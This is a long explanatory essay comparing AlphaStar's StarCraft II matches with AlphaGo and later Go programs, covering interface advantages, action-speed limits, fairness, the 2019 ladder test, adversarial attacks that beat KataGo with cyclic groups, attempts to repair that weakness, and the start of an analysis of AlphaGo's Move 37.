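MaNa said that in some games he saw AlphaStar build many Gateways, which produce basic Protoss troops, but little advanced technology. When a human does this, an all-out attack usually follows. MaNa expected to lose within a minute, so he spent too much on defence and neglected his economy. But AlphaStar never fully committed to its attacks, and it always kept an economy strong enough to keep playing if they failed. In the question session, MaNa named his lack of information as AlphaStar's biggest advantage in these games. He also thought the agents played somewhat similarly in all of them, so he could still learn something from one agent about the next.

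Playing on a single map further reduced the value of human experience. Young points out that players normally must be ready for any of seven maps, which favour different kinds of game, while AlphaStar had trained for only one. DeepMind once tested the agents on the other maps by accident, after someone left a setting blank. Vinyals said the agents still played decently, but not as well as on Catalyst.

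### From observation to command

The raw interface listed the units on the visible map, with properties such as type, position and health. A human player sees one screen of the map in detail, plus a small overview in the corner that shows enemy units as coloured dots. To identify those units, the player has to move the camera to them and lose sight of the previous area.

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar nevertheless had to divide its attention. Its agents switched between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, a rate similar to that of TLO and MaNa. Young replied that this is more like moving one's eyes than moving a camera. A human has to do both, and moving the camera takes extra commands.

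The list also helped against cloaked units, which appear on a human's screen only as a faint shimmer. Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher who blogged about the matches, describes a game in which MaNa built Dark Templar, which are permanently cloaked soldiers. As soon as the Dark Templar came within range, AlphaStar began building Observers, which can detect them. AlphaStar could not overlook the Dark Templar, though like any player it still needed a detector before it could attack them.

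DeepMind reported an average delay of about 350 milliseconds between observation and action. According to Silver, the network took about 50 milliseconds to compute an action, and communication with the game took another 50. With each command, the network also set how long to wait before its next observation, and this wait accounted for the other 250 milliseconds on average.

AlphaStar could respond to some events faster than its average delay of 350 milliseconds. If it had always waited exactly 250 milliseconds between observations, it would have responded about 350 milliseconds after an event that came just after one observation, but only about 100 milliseconds after an event that came just before the next. The real waits also varied, and the network could set short ones in a battle. Viewers who studied DeepMind's chart of the delays pointed out that some were as short as 67 milliseconds.

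AlphaStar sent its commands directly to the game, specifying the units and the exact coordinates. A human has to click a small moving target or drag a box around a group with a mouse, and can easily select the wrong unit. AlphaStar had picked up some wasteful habits from human games, such as repeating an order to move, but this is very different from giving an order to the wrong unit.

### Average speed and short bursts

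StarCraft players usually measure speed in actions per minute (APM). DeepMind published averages of about 280 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, which made AlphaStar look like the slowest of the three.

TLO's number is misleading. Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added a note explaining that his rapid-fire hotkeys and a key binding for regrouping units both registered many extra actions. When a player holds down a key, the computer keeps repeating the command, and Korzekwa notes that a player can set it to repeat more than 100 times a second. At 100 times a second, holding the key for half a second produces 50 actions with one finger movement.

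MaNa's average is a better comparison, but it also includes a lot of idle tapping. Korzekwa examined the second game between MaNa and AlphaStar with replay software and found that MaNa averaged 270 actions per minute (APM) and AlphaStar 180. MaNa also had the higher five-second peak, at 615 against 495. However, he reached it early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, while it was moving individual units, choosing targets and lifting enemy units off the ground to disable them. Korzekwa tried idle tapping in a game of his own and raised his APM from 50 to 130 without playing noticeably better.

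AlphaStar had speed limits, and the program discarded any action that exceeded them. Vinyals listed the limits in the question session and said that DeepMind had based them on human statistics.

| Period | Highest average APM | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

A limit of 600 APM over five seconds allows 600 × 5/60 = 50 actions, but does not say when in the five seconds they have to come. An agent could use all 50 in the first two seconds and then wait for three. During those two seconds, its rate would be

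50 ÷ 2 × 60 = 1,500 APM.

The limits for longer periods would allow such a burst about every ten seconds if the agent did nothing in between. A human can't save up actions for a burst by staying idle.

Irpan reports that viewers saw AlphaStar's actions per minute (APM) reach 900 and sometimes 1,500 during the games. It is hard to tell from these readings how many commands AlphaStar issued, because StarCraft II's built-in counter counts some actions more than once. Vinyals said this was why the counter could show more than 600 APM for five seconds when the agent was within its limit.

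Korzekwa's measurements over five-second periods are more informative. He studied 15 replays of professional players, chosen to include some known for their speed. Outside battle, they often reached 550 to 600 APM. During battle, their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350. After excluding repeated clicks and orders to the player's base, he found no clear case above about 450. One player won a professional game with a battle peak of only 215. In AlphaStar's games against MaNa, he found 14 occasions on which it averaged over 400 APM in battle for five seconds, and six on which it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds. In every game it won, its peak was close to 500 or higher.

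At 500 actions per minute, AlphaStar made about 42 actions in five seconds, compared with 17 to 29 for a professional at 200 to 350. Its actions were also more accurate. The exact figures are uncertain because Korzekwa decided by eye which moments counted as battle, and his software sometimes placed events a few seconds off. But even a fairly big error would not close the gap.

### The Stalker battle

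The fourth game against MaNa is the best-known example of how this speed helped AlphaStar. AlphaStar built a large army of Stalkers, basic Protoss units that shoot from a distance and can learn to "blink", or teleport a short way. MaNa built Immortals, heavily armoured units that normally defeat Stalkers easily. AlphaStar responded with still more Stalkers, which looked like a mistake to most human players.

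AlphaStar divided its Stalkers into three groups and attacked MaNa's army from different sides, controlling all three groups at the same time across about three screens' worth of the map. The groups moved in to shoot and then withdrew, and damaged Stalkers blinked out of danger. AlphaStar gradually destroyed all of MaNa's Immortals and won the game with that battle.

Blinking works so well because a damaged Stalker shoots just as hard as a healthy one. When ten Stalkers lose half their combined health, the army loses half its firepower if the enemy concentrates its fire and kills five, but none if the damage is spread over all ten. To spread it, the player has to repeatedly pick the right Stalker out of a moving crowd just before it dies. MaNa could do this for one group at a time. To do it for three, he would have needed to keep moving the camera between them and find the damaged units again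 each time.

This win is hard to classify as either strategy or speed. Building Stalkers against Immortals is usually a bad plan for a human, but it was a good one for AlphaStar because the agent could control its Stalkers so precisely. Training rewarded the agents for winning with the interface they had, so they learned strategies that suited it. Irpan thought the heavy use of Stalkers might work only with superhuman control, in which case human players could learn little from it.

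### Strategy or speed

DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, both in its overall plans and in battle, and not through faster clicking, faster reactions or the raw interface. It had some good evidence that decisions mattered, since speed without good judgement had clearly not been enough for earlier programs. They had played StarCraft in competitions for years, some with tens of thousands of distinct actions per minute, but according to Choi, none had beaten even strong casual players.

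The professionals also saw new ideas in AlphaStar's play. TLO said that it "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head". For example, human players usually stop adding workers to a base before it reaches its full mining capacity, because each extra worker brings in less. AlphaStar kept building them, which delayed its second base but left it with workers to spare when an enemy raid killed some. MaNa used the idea himself in the January game.

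Irpan adds that even controlling units in battle takes judgement. A player has to decide whether to attack or retreat based on which units are present, where they are, and where the rest of the enemy army might be. Acting quickly doesn't help a player who attacks at the wrong time. Irpan was impressed by how well AlphaStar made these decisions, including in the Stalker battle.

Critics accepted that AlphaStar made good decisions but doubted that those decisions would have beaten MaNa without superhuman control. Aleksi Pietikäinen objected in an essay that DeepMind claimed AlphaStar played within human-like limits when it was winning by exceeding them. Young described a battle that AlphaStar won through precise control, even though it attacked uphill through a narrow passage with fewer and weaker units, choices that would normally be mistakes. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won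 through speed, though he found the question harder to settle than many critics did.

In DeepMind's announcement, MaNa praised AlphaStar's "advanced moves and different strategies" and its human style of play. But when asked in the public session whether its victories came from decisions or mechanics, he answered mechanics. He said AlphaStar had won whenever the two armies were about the same size, and that there had been few crucial decisions to make. TLO thought the bursts of speed might be a problem, but that it was too early to tell from so few games.

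DeepMind's main argument against the critics was based on the new agent with the camera interface. After seven days of training, it was almost as strong on DeepMind's internal rating list as an agent with the raw interface. This suggests that the raw interface added little when agents played one another. The comparison doesn't show how much clicking speed or accuracy mattered, because both agents had a similar advantage over a human in these. The rating is also a doubtful guide to games against people, because the wide view may matter much more against an opponent who has to move a camera with a mouse.

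By April, Vinyals had accepted part of the criticism. He told the podcast that the limit on actions was "probably set a bit too high" and that some agents had drawn objections by combining high speed with precision. He also said that AlphaStar was not superhuman and that its agents were certainly beatable.

The failure of the earlier programs shows that AlphaStar needed good judgement to win, but not that its judgement would have been enough at human speed. The best test would have been to slow down the same agents in battle and have MaNa play them again. Later versions, which had tighter limits, provide some indirect evidence. In a Rock Paper Shotgun interview about that work, a speaker recalled that agents had often relied on a single kind of unit and one perfectly executed attack, and that strategies became more varied soon after the restrictions. This fits the critics' view that speed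 had allowed AlphaStar to win with simple plans. It also suggests that the same training method could produce better strategy when speed was less useful.

Speed probably contributed a lot to the 5–0 score against MaNa, since he was a specialist and the battles were often decisive. The case for speed is weaker in the games against TLO, because Korzekwa's battle measurements do not cover them and TLO was playing his second race. Fraser Brown reported in *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss* (2019) that TLO put himself in the top 1 percent of Protoss players but below professional level. AlphaStar may not have needed superhuman control to beat him.

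### The live loss

The prototype that played MaNa on 24 January 2019 had to decide where to point its camera and could give commands only to places on the screen. It still received a list of units rather than an image, and it did not use a mouse. DeepMind had trained it for half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December.

AlphaStar gained an early economic lead by sending Oracles, fast aircraft that are good at killing workers, into MaNa's base. MaNa then loaded two Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and dropped them at the edge of AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar brought its whole army home to deal with them. MaNa picked the Immortals up and flew away, then came back once the army had set out again.

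AlphaStar kept repeating this response. It could have left a few Stalkers behind to guard the base, or built a Phoenix, an aircraft that can shoot down transports. Instead it kept building Oracles, which can't attack other aircraft. Its army was larger than MaNa's but kept walking back and forth. MaNa used the delay to build a strong force of Immortals and upgrade its weapons. AlphaStar still had mostly basic units when he attacked, and he won the game. Afterwards he said that AlphaStar had been too stubborn about winning with basic units to develop more advanced ones.

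Many viewers blamed the camera for the loss, since AlphaStar had won ten games without it and lost the first one with it. The agent's play offers some support for this. Korzekwa noticed that it was worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to divide its army, which could follow from having to remember what was off the screen. But its trouble with the Warp Prism is harder to explain this way. AlphaStar responded each time it appeared, so the agent had evidently detected the transport, but it chose a poor response.

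Korzekwa suspects that the January agent's shorter training also played a part. The agents that faced MaNa in December had trained for only one week longer than those that had faced TLO, but beat them 94 percent of the time in DeepMind's internal games. The comparison is not exact, because the January agent trained against a league that was already strong. DeepMind internally rated it above 7,000, about as high as the agents that beat MaNa in December. If that rating was right, lack of training should not have made it much weaker than they were. DeepMind's evidence that the camera made little difference also depended on that rating being right.

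The earlier agents may have had the same weakness. The agents learned to defend only against tactics that other agents in the league used, and perhaps none of them had used a transport as MaNa did. TLO said the earlier agents also often pulled back much of their army to deal with a small raid. By January, MaNa had played five games against AlphaStar and knew something about his opponent. He might have beaten one of the December agents with the same trick if he had thought of it then.

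Silver said he could not tell whether the camera, the shorter training or the different training opponents had caused the weakness. One game is not enough to separate these causes. By the method used for the Seoul match, a single loss is compatible with any win rate up to 97.5 percent, so it does not even establish that this agent was weaker than the earlier ones. To measure the effect of the camera, DeepMind would have needed to train two agents in the same way and with the same speed limits, one with each interface, and have both play a series of games against the same player. The later ladder version does not isolate the camera's effect either, because DeepMind also changed the speed limits.

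## Comparing the two kinds of advantage

Most objections to AlphaStar's ten wins were about what it could see and how fast it could act. AlphaGo ran on 48 of Google's chips, but hardly anyone raised those objections against it, because Go players make one move per turn, while StarCraft II is played in real time.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) calls a contest unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Which circumstances those are depends on the game. Strength is a fair advantage in weightlifting but not in chess. The paper lists seven dimensions on which a human and a program can differ, and the two matches compare on them as follows.

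| Dimension | AlphaGo against Lee | AlphaStar against MaNa, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Input (what a player perceives) | Both saw the whole board | AlphaStar received a list of every visible unit, MaNa saw one screen and a small overview map |
| Output (how a player acts) | One stone per turn for both | AlphaStar sent exact commands directly, MaNa used a mouse and keyboard |
| Computing power | 48 TPUs and a deep search | One desktop graphics processor and no search |
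| Experience | Tens of millions of self-play games | Up to 200 years of play per agent |
| Knowledge | AlphaGo learned from 160,000 human games, Lee had a few old AlphaGo games | AlphaStar learned from recorded human games, MaNa had no games by the agent he was about to face |
| Psychology | Only Lee could tire or lose heart | Only MaNa could |
| Common sense | Of little use | Of little use |

The list does not include the chance to adapt during a match, but Canaan and colleagues raise a related question about preparation. If a program can study human games, it might be fair to let the human study many of the program's games, a summary of its favourite openings and perhaps its source code. Lee had none of this, but unlike MaNa, he played the same program five times.

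### Turns and real time

In game one, Lee played 93 moves in a little over an hour and a half, or about one a minute, and putting a stone on the board takes a second or two. In the StarCraft game that Korzekwa measured, MaNa averaged 270 actions a minute, or one every 0.22 seconds.

If someone had told Lee AlphaGo's moves during the match, he could have played every one of them and been exactly as strong as AlphaGo. MaNa could not have carried out AlphaStar's commands in the Stalker battle even if someone had read them to him, because they came too fast and in three places at once. AlphaGo's advantage over Lee was therefore entirely in choosing moves, while AlphaStar's advantage over MaNa was partly in choosing actions and partly in executing them.

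A person entered Lee's moves into the system and placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. As Canaan and colleagues point out, a camera and a robotic arm could have done this, but they would not have made AlphaGo a better Go player or the match any fairer.

Computing speed matters in Go because the clock limits how long a player can calculate, and a faster machine can examine more lines of play before it has to move. Canaan and colleagues compare this kind of search to giving a human extra boards and pieces to try out variations, which competitions forbid. AlphaStar did not search, so AlphaGo had the larger advantage in computing power during the game.

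AlphaGo's computing advantage over Lee Sedol is hard to measure. One could compare power consumption, but nobody knows how much of a player's energy goes into the game rather than into keeping the body alive. One could also count the positions each side examines, and by that measure the computer has a large advantage. The cost of the machine matters for whether it could replace a person at a job, but it has little to do with who plays better Go.

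Experience is easier to estimate. Lee had been a professional for 21 years, and at three games a day he would have played about 23,000 games. DeepMind trained the October 2015 value network on positions from 30 million games, roughly 1,300 times as many. A StarCraft player who practised eight hours a day for ten years would play about 175,000 ten-minute games, and the most experienced AlphaStar agents played the equivalent of 10.5 million, or 60 times as many. These ratios are crude, but they show that both programs learned far more slowly per game than people do, though this doesn't make their play any weaker.

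Human competitions generally treat these differences as part of a player's skill. A person who has practised more, calculates further ahead or stays calmer under pressure is the better player. But organisers regulate what Canaan and colleagues call input and output, for example with weight classes and bans on performance-enhancing drugs. By this standard, AlphaGo's advantages over Lee were mostly legitimate, while some of AlphaStar's over MaNa were questionable.

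### Execution as part of the skill

A defender of AlphaStar could reply that execution is part of StarCraft. Professionals spend years training for speed and accuracy, and no tournament penalises the quicker player. If MaNa had beaten a slower human through better control of his Stalkers, people would have called it a deserved win.

This is a good reply as long as the speed is within human reach. Beyond that, the game changes. Vinyals and colleagues accept this in their *Nature* paper, writing that StarCraft's designers had human limits in mind and that removing those limits "changes the nature of the game". In the Stalker battle, AlphaStar controlled its Stalkers so precisely that they were in effect stronger units.

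According to Canaan and colleagues, Peter Stone and others used a similar standard in planning a future soccer match between humans and robots. They wanted rules that preserve "the essence of the game", so that if the robots won, most people would agree that they had won at soccer. For instance, a robot should not be able to run much faster than a person. Esports organisers already apply such a rule to humans, and have disqualified players for using a mouse that could run programmed sequences of commands.

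Haomiao Huang, whose essay Canaan and colleagues discuss, defended AlphaStar differently. He argued that DeepMind was developing methods for complex real-world problems, where it is good for a program to find strategies that exploit its own strengths. This is a reasonable argument for building fast programs, but it does not help decide whether AlphaStar made better decisions than MaNa.

Critics can also demand too much fairness. They could insist that a StarCraft program work from the pixels on the screen, and then that it move a physical mouse with a robotic arm. They could even dismiss any win as mere calculation, in which case no program could ever show mastery of a game. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would require an opponent that was essentially a flesh-and-blood human. They are probably right if the match is meant to test for human-level intelligence in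 general. But an experiment can answer the narrower question of whether the program still wins when its designers restrict its view and its commands to roughly what a human has.

### The ladder test of 2019

DeepMind worked with professional players and Blizzard employees to set the conditions for the ladder games. AlphaStar now had to move a camera to see all the details of an enemy unit and to give certain commands, such as placing a building. It could still select any set of its own units anywhere on the map, which a human can do only with less flexible groups prepared in advance. It could also target locations outside the camera's view more accurately than a human, though it was less accurate than a human inside the view.

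AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. According to DeepMind, one such action could combine selecting units, choosing an ability and choosing a target, and the game's own counter registers up to three actions for it. Camera movements also used up the allowance, although the game does not count them. At the limit, AlphaStar could therefore make

22 × 12 = 264 of its own actions per minute,

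which the game's counter could show as up to 264 × 3 = 792 APM. It is difficult to judge from these numbers how strict the limit was, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that converting between the two counts is not simple.

DeepMind also reported effective actions per minute, a StarCraft II measure meant to exclude redundant commands. With Protoss, AlphaStar averaged 187 with a maximum of 587, while human players averaged 165 with a maximum of 1,814. AlphaStar's averages were also slightly higher with Terran (183 against 174) and Zerg (211 against 205). DeepMind stressed that AlphaStar's peaks were lower than those of humans. However, 1,814 actions per minute is about 30 per second, and no person can give useful commands that fast. The human peaks probably include the same kind of keyboard repetition that had inflated TLO's average in the earlier matches. None of these figures covers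 battles separately, so they can't show whether AlphaStar still had the advantage Korzekwa had found in battles.

The program also reacted more slowly than in the earlier matches, taking about 480 milliseconds compared with 350. It took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and carry out a command, then waited another 370 milliseconds on average before its next observation.

TLO, who had advised DeepMind on the restrictions, wrote in a statement in the *Nature* paper that AlphaStar's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman, and that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once. Overall he found it "very fair". His opinion carries weight because he had also played the December version, but he was a member of the team and an author of the paper. Some players on the ladder had a different impression. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players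 at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that they found three accounts with exactly the same number of games, watched the replays and saw actions that would be extremely difficult or impossible for a human. AlphaStar lost its anonymity this way during the middle stage of the test, and DeepMind then switched accounts regularly.

In the final stage, AlphaStar played 30 games with each race, on four of the seven maps then in use.

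| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Ranked players below it | Wins against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 | 18 of 30 |

The European server had about 90,000 ranked players, so these percentages mean that some 60 players ranked above the Protoss agent, 130 above the Terran agent and 220 above the Zerg agent. Under Blizzard's rating model, a player as strong as the Protoss agent would beat one as strong as the Zerg agent about 78 percent of the time, although DeepMind had trained both for 44 days in the same league.

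The test is good evidence that AlphaStar did not depend on the unrestricted view and faster bursts it had in December. A version trained only to imitate people, without self-play, had an average rating of 3,699, better than 84 percent of players. Its interface gave it the same precision as the final version, so the large difference between them must come from what the final version learned in the league. That could include better control of units as well as better plans.

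Vinyals and colleagues also tested the effect of speed more directly. In a simplified setting, with one map and only Protoss, they trained agents under different action limits and rated them against a fixed set of other agents. Agents with the normal limit reached 1,540 points. Halving the limit lowered the rating by only 4 points, while cutting it to a tenth lowered the rating to 1,145. Surprisingly, doubling the limit also lowered the rating, to 1,411, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. The researchers suggest that agents with more actions may have used their training to refine battle tactics instead of learning a variety of strategies. This is the best available evidence that speed had made the December agents' strategies simpler. But the opponents were all programs, and the results might have been different against people, who can't defend against very fast attacks the way a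 program can.

In a similar experiment, the camera restriction lowered the win rate of agents trained only by imitation from 96 percent to 87 percent against the game's built-in Elite opponent. In January 2019, DeepMind had reported almost no difference between its interfaces with and without a camera restriction.

### Grandmaster and world champion

Researchers disagreed about how strong AlphaStar was. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he had not expected AI to become "essentially" superhuman at StarCraft so soon. Dave Churchill of Memorial University of Newfoundland, who works on StarCraft programs, called AlphaStar the strongest program yet for any StarCraft game but "not yet even close" to world-champion level. He thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

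The ladder results fit Churchill's description better. AlphaStar lost 29 of its 90 final games, and a human rated around 6,660 could expect to beat even the Protoss agent three times out of four. DeepMind considered its benchmark met and ended the StarCraft project without arranging a formal match against a world champion.

Churchill's point about unfamiliar strategies is harder to check, because AlphaStar played many different people on the ladder and nobody got a long series against it. OpenAI's agents for Dota 2, a video game between teams of five, show why a long series matters. In April 2019 OpenAI let people around the world play against them for four days. The agents won 99.4 percent of the competitive games, but Canaan and colleagues note that one human team beat them ten times in a row. A win rate over all players gives almost no sign of such a team.

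In 2020 a team at the Chinese company inspir.ai presented StarCraft Commander, which it had trained with about a tenth of AlphaStar's computing power. The team reported wins against Grandmaster players in test matches and against professionals at a live event. In 2023 DeepMind researchers published *AlphaStar Unplugged*, a benchmark for programs that learn only from recorded games. Their best agents beat the earlier version of AlphaStar trained only by imitation about 90 percent of the time. Neither project included a match with a world champion, so neither shows how these programs compare with the best humans.

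### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

By then, it seemed settled that programs were better than humans at Go. Soon after AlphaGo Zero, free programs became much stronger than any human. The strongest of these is KataGo, which its developer, David Wu, released in 2019. Much like DeepMind's later Go programs, it trains by self-play and chooses moves with a neural network and tree search. Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's best players, won a match against KataGo in 2026, but he received a two-stone handicap.

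*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. In ordinary self-play, a program learns from both sides of its games, but this program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its internal weights. Because the program would have learned little from losing every game, they started it against older, weaker versions of KataGo and gradually moved on to stronger ones with more search.

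The first successful attack relied on passing. A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. The attacking program got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules, then passed too and won. This worked in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, but it was a rather artificial trick. The researchers blocked it with a rule about when KataGo could pass and ran the training again.

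The second training run produced a different attack, called the cyclic attack. The attacking program lets KataGo surround one of its groups with a large ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills the empty points next to it until it can capture the whole ring. A human player can see the danger many moves ahead, with plenty of time to prevent it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

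KataGo's search is usually measured in visits, where one visit is one simulation. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the cyclic attack won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against it. When KataGo used a million visits per move, the attack still won 82 percent of 50 games, and at ten million it won 72 percent of 50. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. The attacking program used only 600 visits per move. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

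Amateurs beat the attacking program easily, because it is bad at Go in general. This makes it impossible to give all the players consistent ratings. KataGo beats the amateurs, so its rating *r* must be higher than theirs, and the same reasoning applies to the other two pairs:

*r*(KataGo) > *r*(amateur) > *r*(attacker) > *r*(KataGo).

No set of numbers satisfies this. Ratings such as Elo are based on the assumption that if player A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. That is a good approximation when all the players are trying to play well in general, but it fails here.

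People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player and one of the researchers, learned it by studying the program's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people then used cyclic attacks against several more leading programs. Wang and colleagues point out that, as far as they know, none of the many professionals and enthusiasts who had used KataGo for years had discovered the weakness. Lee had five games in one week to look for weaknesses in AlphaGo, so he was very unlikely to find one like this.

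The Seoul version of AlphaGo may not have had this weakness. DeepMind never released it, and it differed from KataGo in several ways, including its use of human games in training. But a separate group led by Finbarr Timbers trained attackers against a private copy of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program. According to Wang and colleagues, the attackers won 90 percent of games when the copy used no search and 65 percent when it used 800 visits. AlphaGo probably also had weaknesses that a specialised opponent could have exploited, even if they were not the same ones.

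### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacking program could no longer win a game against a new version that used even a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained their program further against the improved KataGo, and the retrained program won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

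Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others in more detail, and new attacks succeeded against all three. For one of the others, they alternated between training an attacking program and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that it combines information from small neighbourhoods of points, and Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings.

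| Version under attack | Kind of attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, extra training positions | Non-cyclic ("gift") | 512 | 91% |
| Same | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more training positions | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
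| Transformer program | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack is the only one in the table without a ring. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier whole-board position. This attack works much less well when KataGo searches more.

The defences had some effect. The separately trained cyclic attack in the table won only 4 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and *Beyond the Board*, a research summary on the website of the non-profit FAR.AI, gives 27 percent for the December 2023 cyclic attack at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stays the same took few resources. But a new variation, often trained with a small fraction of the program's computing power, could get around the defence. To a human, the variations look almost identical and are about equally easy to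 stop.

The results for the transformer make it unlikely that convolutional networks alone cause the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against itself rarely sees large rings, and its opponent has the same weakness and never exploits it. Ordinary fights between groups come up all the time, and self-play programs handle those extremely well.

The most promising later result comes from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which alternates convolutional and transformer layers in one network. The original cyclic attack beat this network in 23.91 percent of games, compared with 70.44 percent for a purely convolutional network of similar size. The test covered 30 games from each of 24 openings, according to the full version of the paper. However, it used the existing attacking program,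 not one trained against the new network, and KataGo's first repair had also done well in that kind of test. The result shows that the new network handles rings better, but its defence against a newly trained attack is untested.

KataGo has continued to improve. The update log on its training site lists strong new networks in March and April 2026 but doesn't mention any tests against cyclic attacks. It also notes that the ratings may be slightly inflated because KataGo's networks play only one another. KataGo has since introduced transformer networks, which misread complicated fights less often according to AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses them. That would be useful progress in ordinary positions, but an attacking program steers games into unusual ones. Go Magic's edited interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still lists circular groups among the weaknesses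 of Go programs.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

A win rate against many opponents measures average strength. If a program meets opponent *i* with probability *w*ᵢ and beats that opponent with probability *p*ᵢ, its average win rate is the sum of the products *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ. Worst-case strength is the smallest *p*ᵢ. An opponent the program almost never meets barely affects the average, even if that opponent always wins. At 4,096 visits, KataGo's average win rate against people was close to 1 in 2022, while its worst case was below 0.03.

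AlphaStar's developers had to deal with this difference during training, because StarCraft strategies often beat one another in cycles. Vinyals and colleagues compared simple self-play with a mixture of self-play and games against past versions. The ratings, 1,519 for self-play and 1,540 for the mixture, showed little of the improvement. Against the past version that was hardest for each agent to beat, self-play agents won 46 percent of games on average, while agents trained on the mixture won 71 percent.

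For the final AlphaStar, DeepMind also added agents called exploiters to the league. Some of these trained only to beat the current main agents, in order to expose their weaknesses. This is quite similar to the method that later worked against KataGo, except that DeepMind used it during training. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both mention training with a varied population, like AlphaStar's league, as a possible way to make Go programs more robust.

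The evidence does not show that AlphaStar was harder to exploit than AlphaGo. The exploiters could find only some of its weaknesses, and MaNa said that he could still see others in the final version. Nobody has published an attack on the final AlphaStar that used thousands of games against a fixed copy, as the attack on KataGo did. Both programs' worst cases therefore remain unknown, and only their average results can be compared. AlphaGo won four of its five games against one of the best players in the world, while AlphaStar at restricted speed was about as good as a strong professional playing slightly below his best.

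### How far "strategy against speed" goes

The common summary that AlphaGo won through strategy and AlphaStar through speed describes the Stalker battle well, but is less accurate about the two programs as a whole. Although placing stones quickly is no help in Go, AlphaGo also depended on fast calculation, since it was far weaker without its search. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level after DeepMind had slowed it down, and in DeepMind's experiments, agents with no speed limit were weaker than those with one.

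"Strategy" is also too broad a word for what Go programs do well. KataGo chooses better moves than any human in almost every normal position, but it can misjudge a huge group that an amateur would see is about to die.

It may be more useful to compare the programs by how much of their play humans could adopt. Go players could try any move AlphaGo made as soon as they had seen it. No one can copy AlphaStar's control of three groups of Stalkers at once, but within weeks of losing to it, MaNa had copied its habit of building extra workers. Diego Schwimer, a professional who plays as Kelazhur, told DeepMind that the final version made him question how much of the game professionals had really explored.

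## Move 37: how it was chosen and how players judged it

AlphaGo played the best-known move of the Seoul match early in game two, when most of the board was empty and no group of stones was in danger. People have since called the move brilliant and creative, and have said that it won the game. The evidence for these claims varies a good deal, and the last is probably false.

### The position and the move

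Go records name a point by its column and row. The columns run from A on the left to T on the right, leaving out I. AlphaGo played Black. With move 36, Lee placed a white stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right edge, to stake out territory on that side. AlphaGo answered with move 37 at P10, diagonally next to Lee's stone and one line further from the edge. This is a shoulder hit, which presses the opponent towards the side of the board. The opponent gets territory there, while the player who presses builds strength facing the centre.

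Shoulder hits are common, but usually against a stone on the third line. According to a Go saying that DeepMind quotes in an article on AlphaGo's new ideas, the fourth line is for influence, the third is for territory and the second brings only defeat. A stone on the third line has two empty points between it and the edge, while a stone on the fourth has three. By pressing from the fifth line, AlphaGo was therefore offering Lee 50% more territory for each stone along the side. Most players thought this was too much to give away for influence in the centre.

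*Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written between games two and three, describes how P10 at first looked like a beginner's move, because White could apparently reply at Q10 and secure the whole right side. Sides and corners are valuable because they are easier to surround than the centre, and 192 of the board's 361 points lie on the first three lines.

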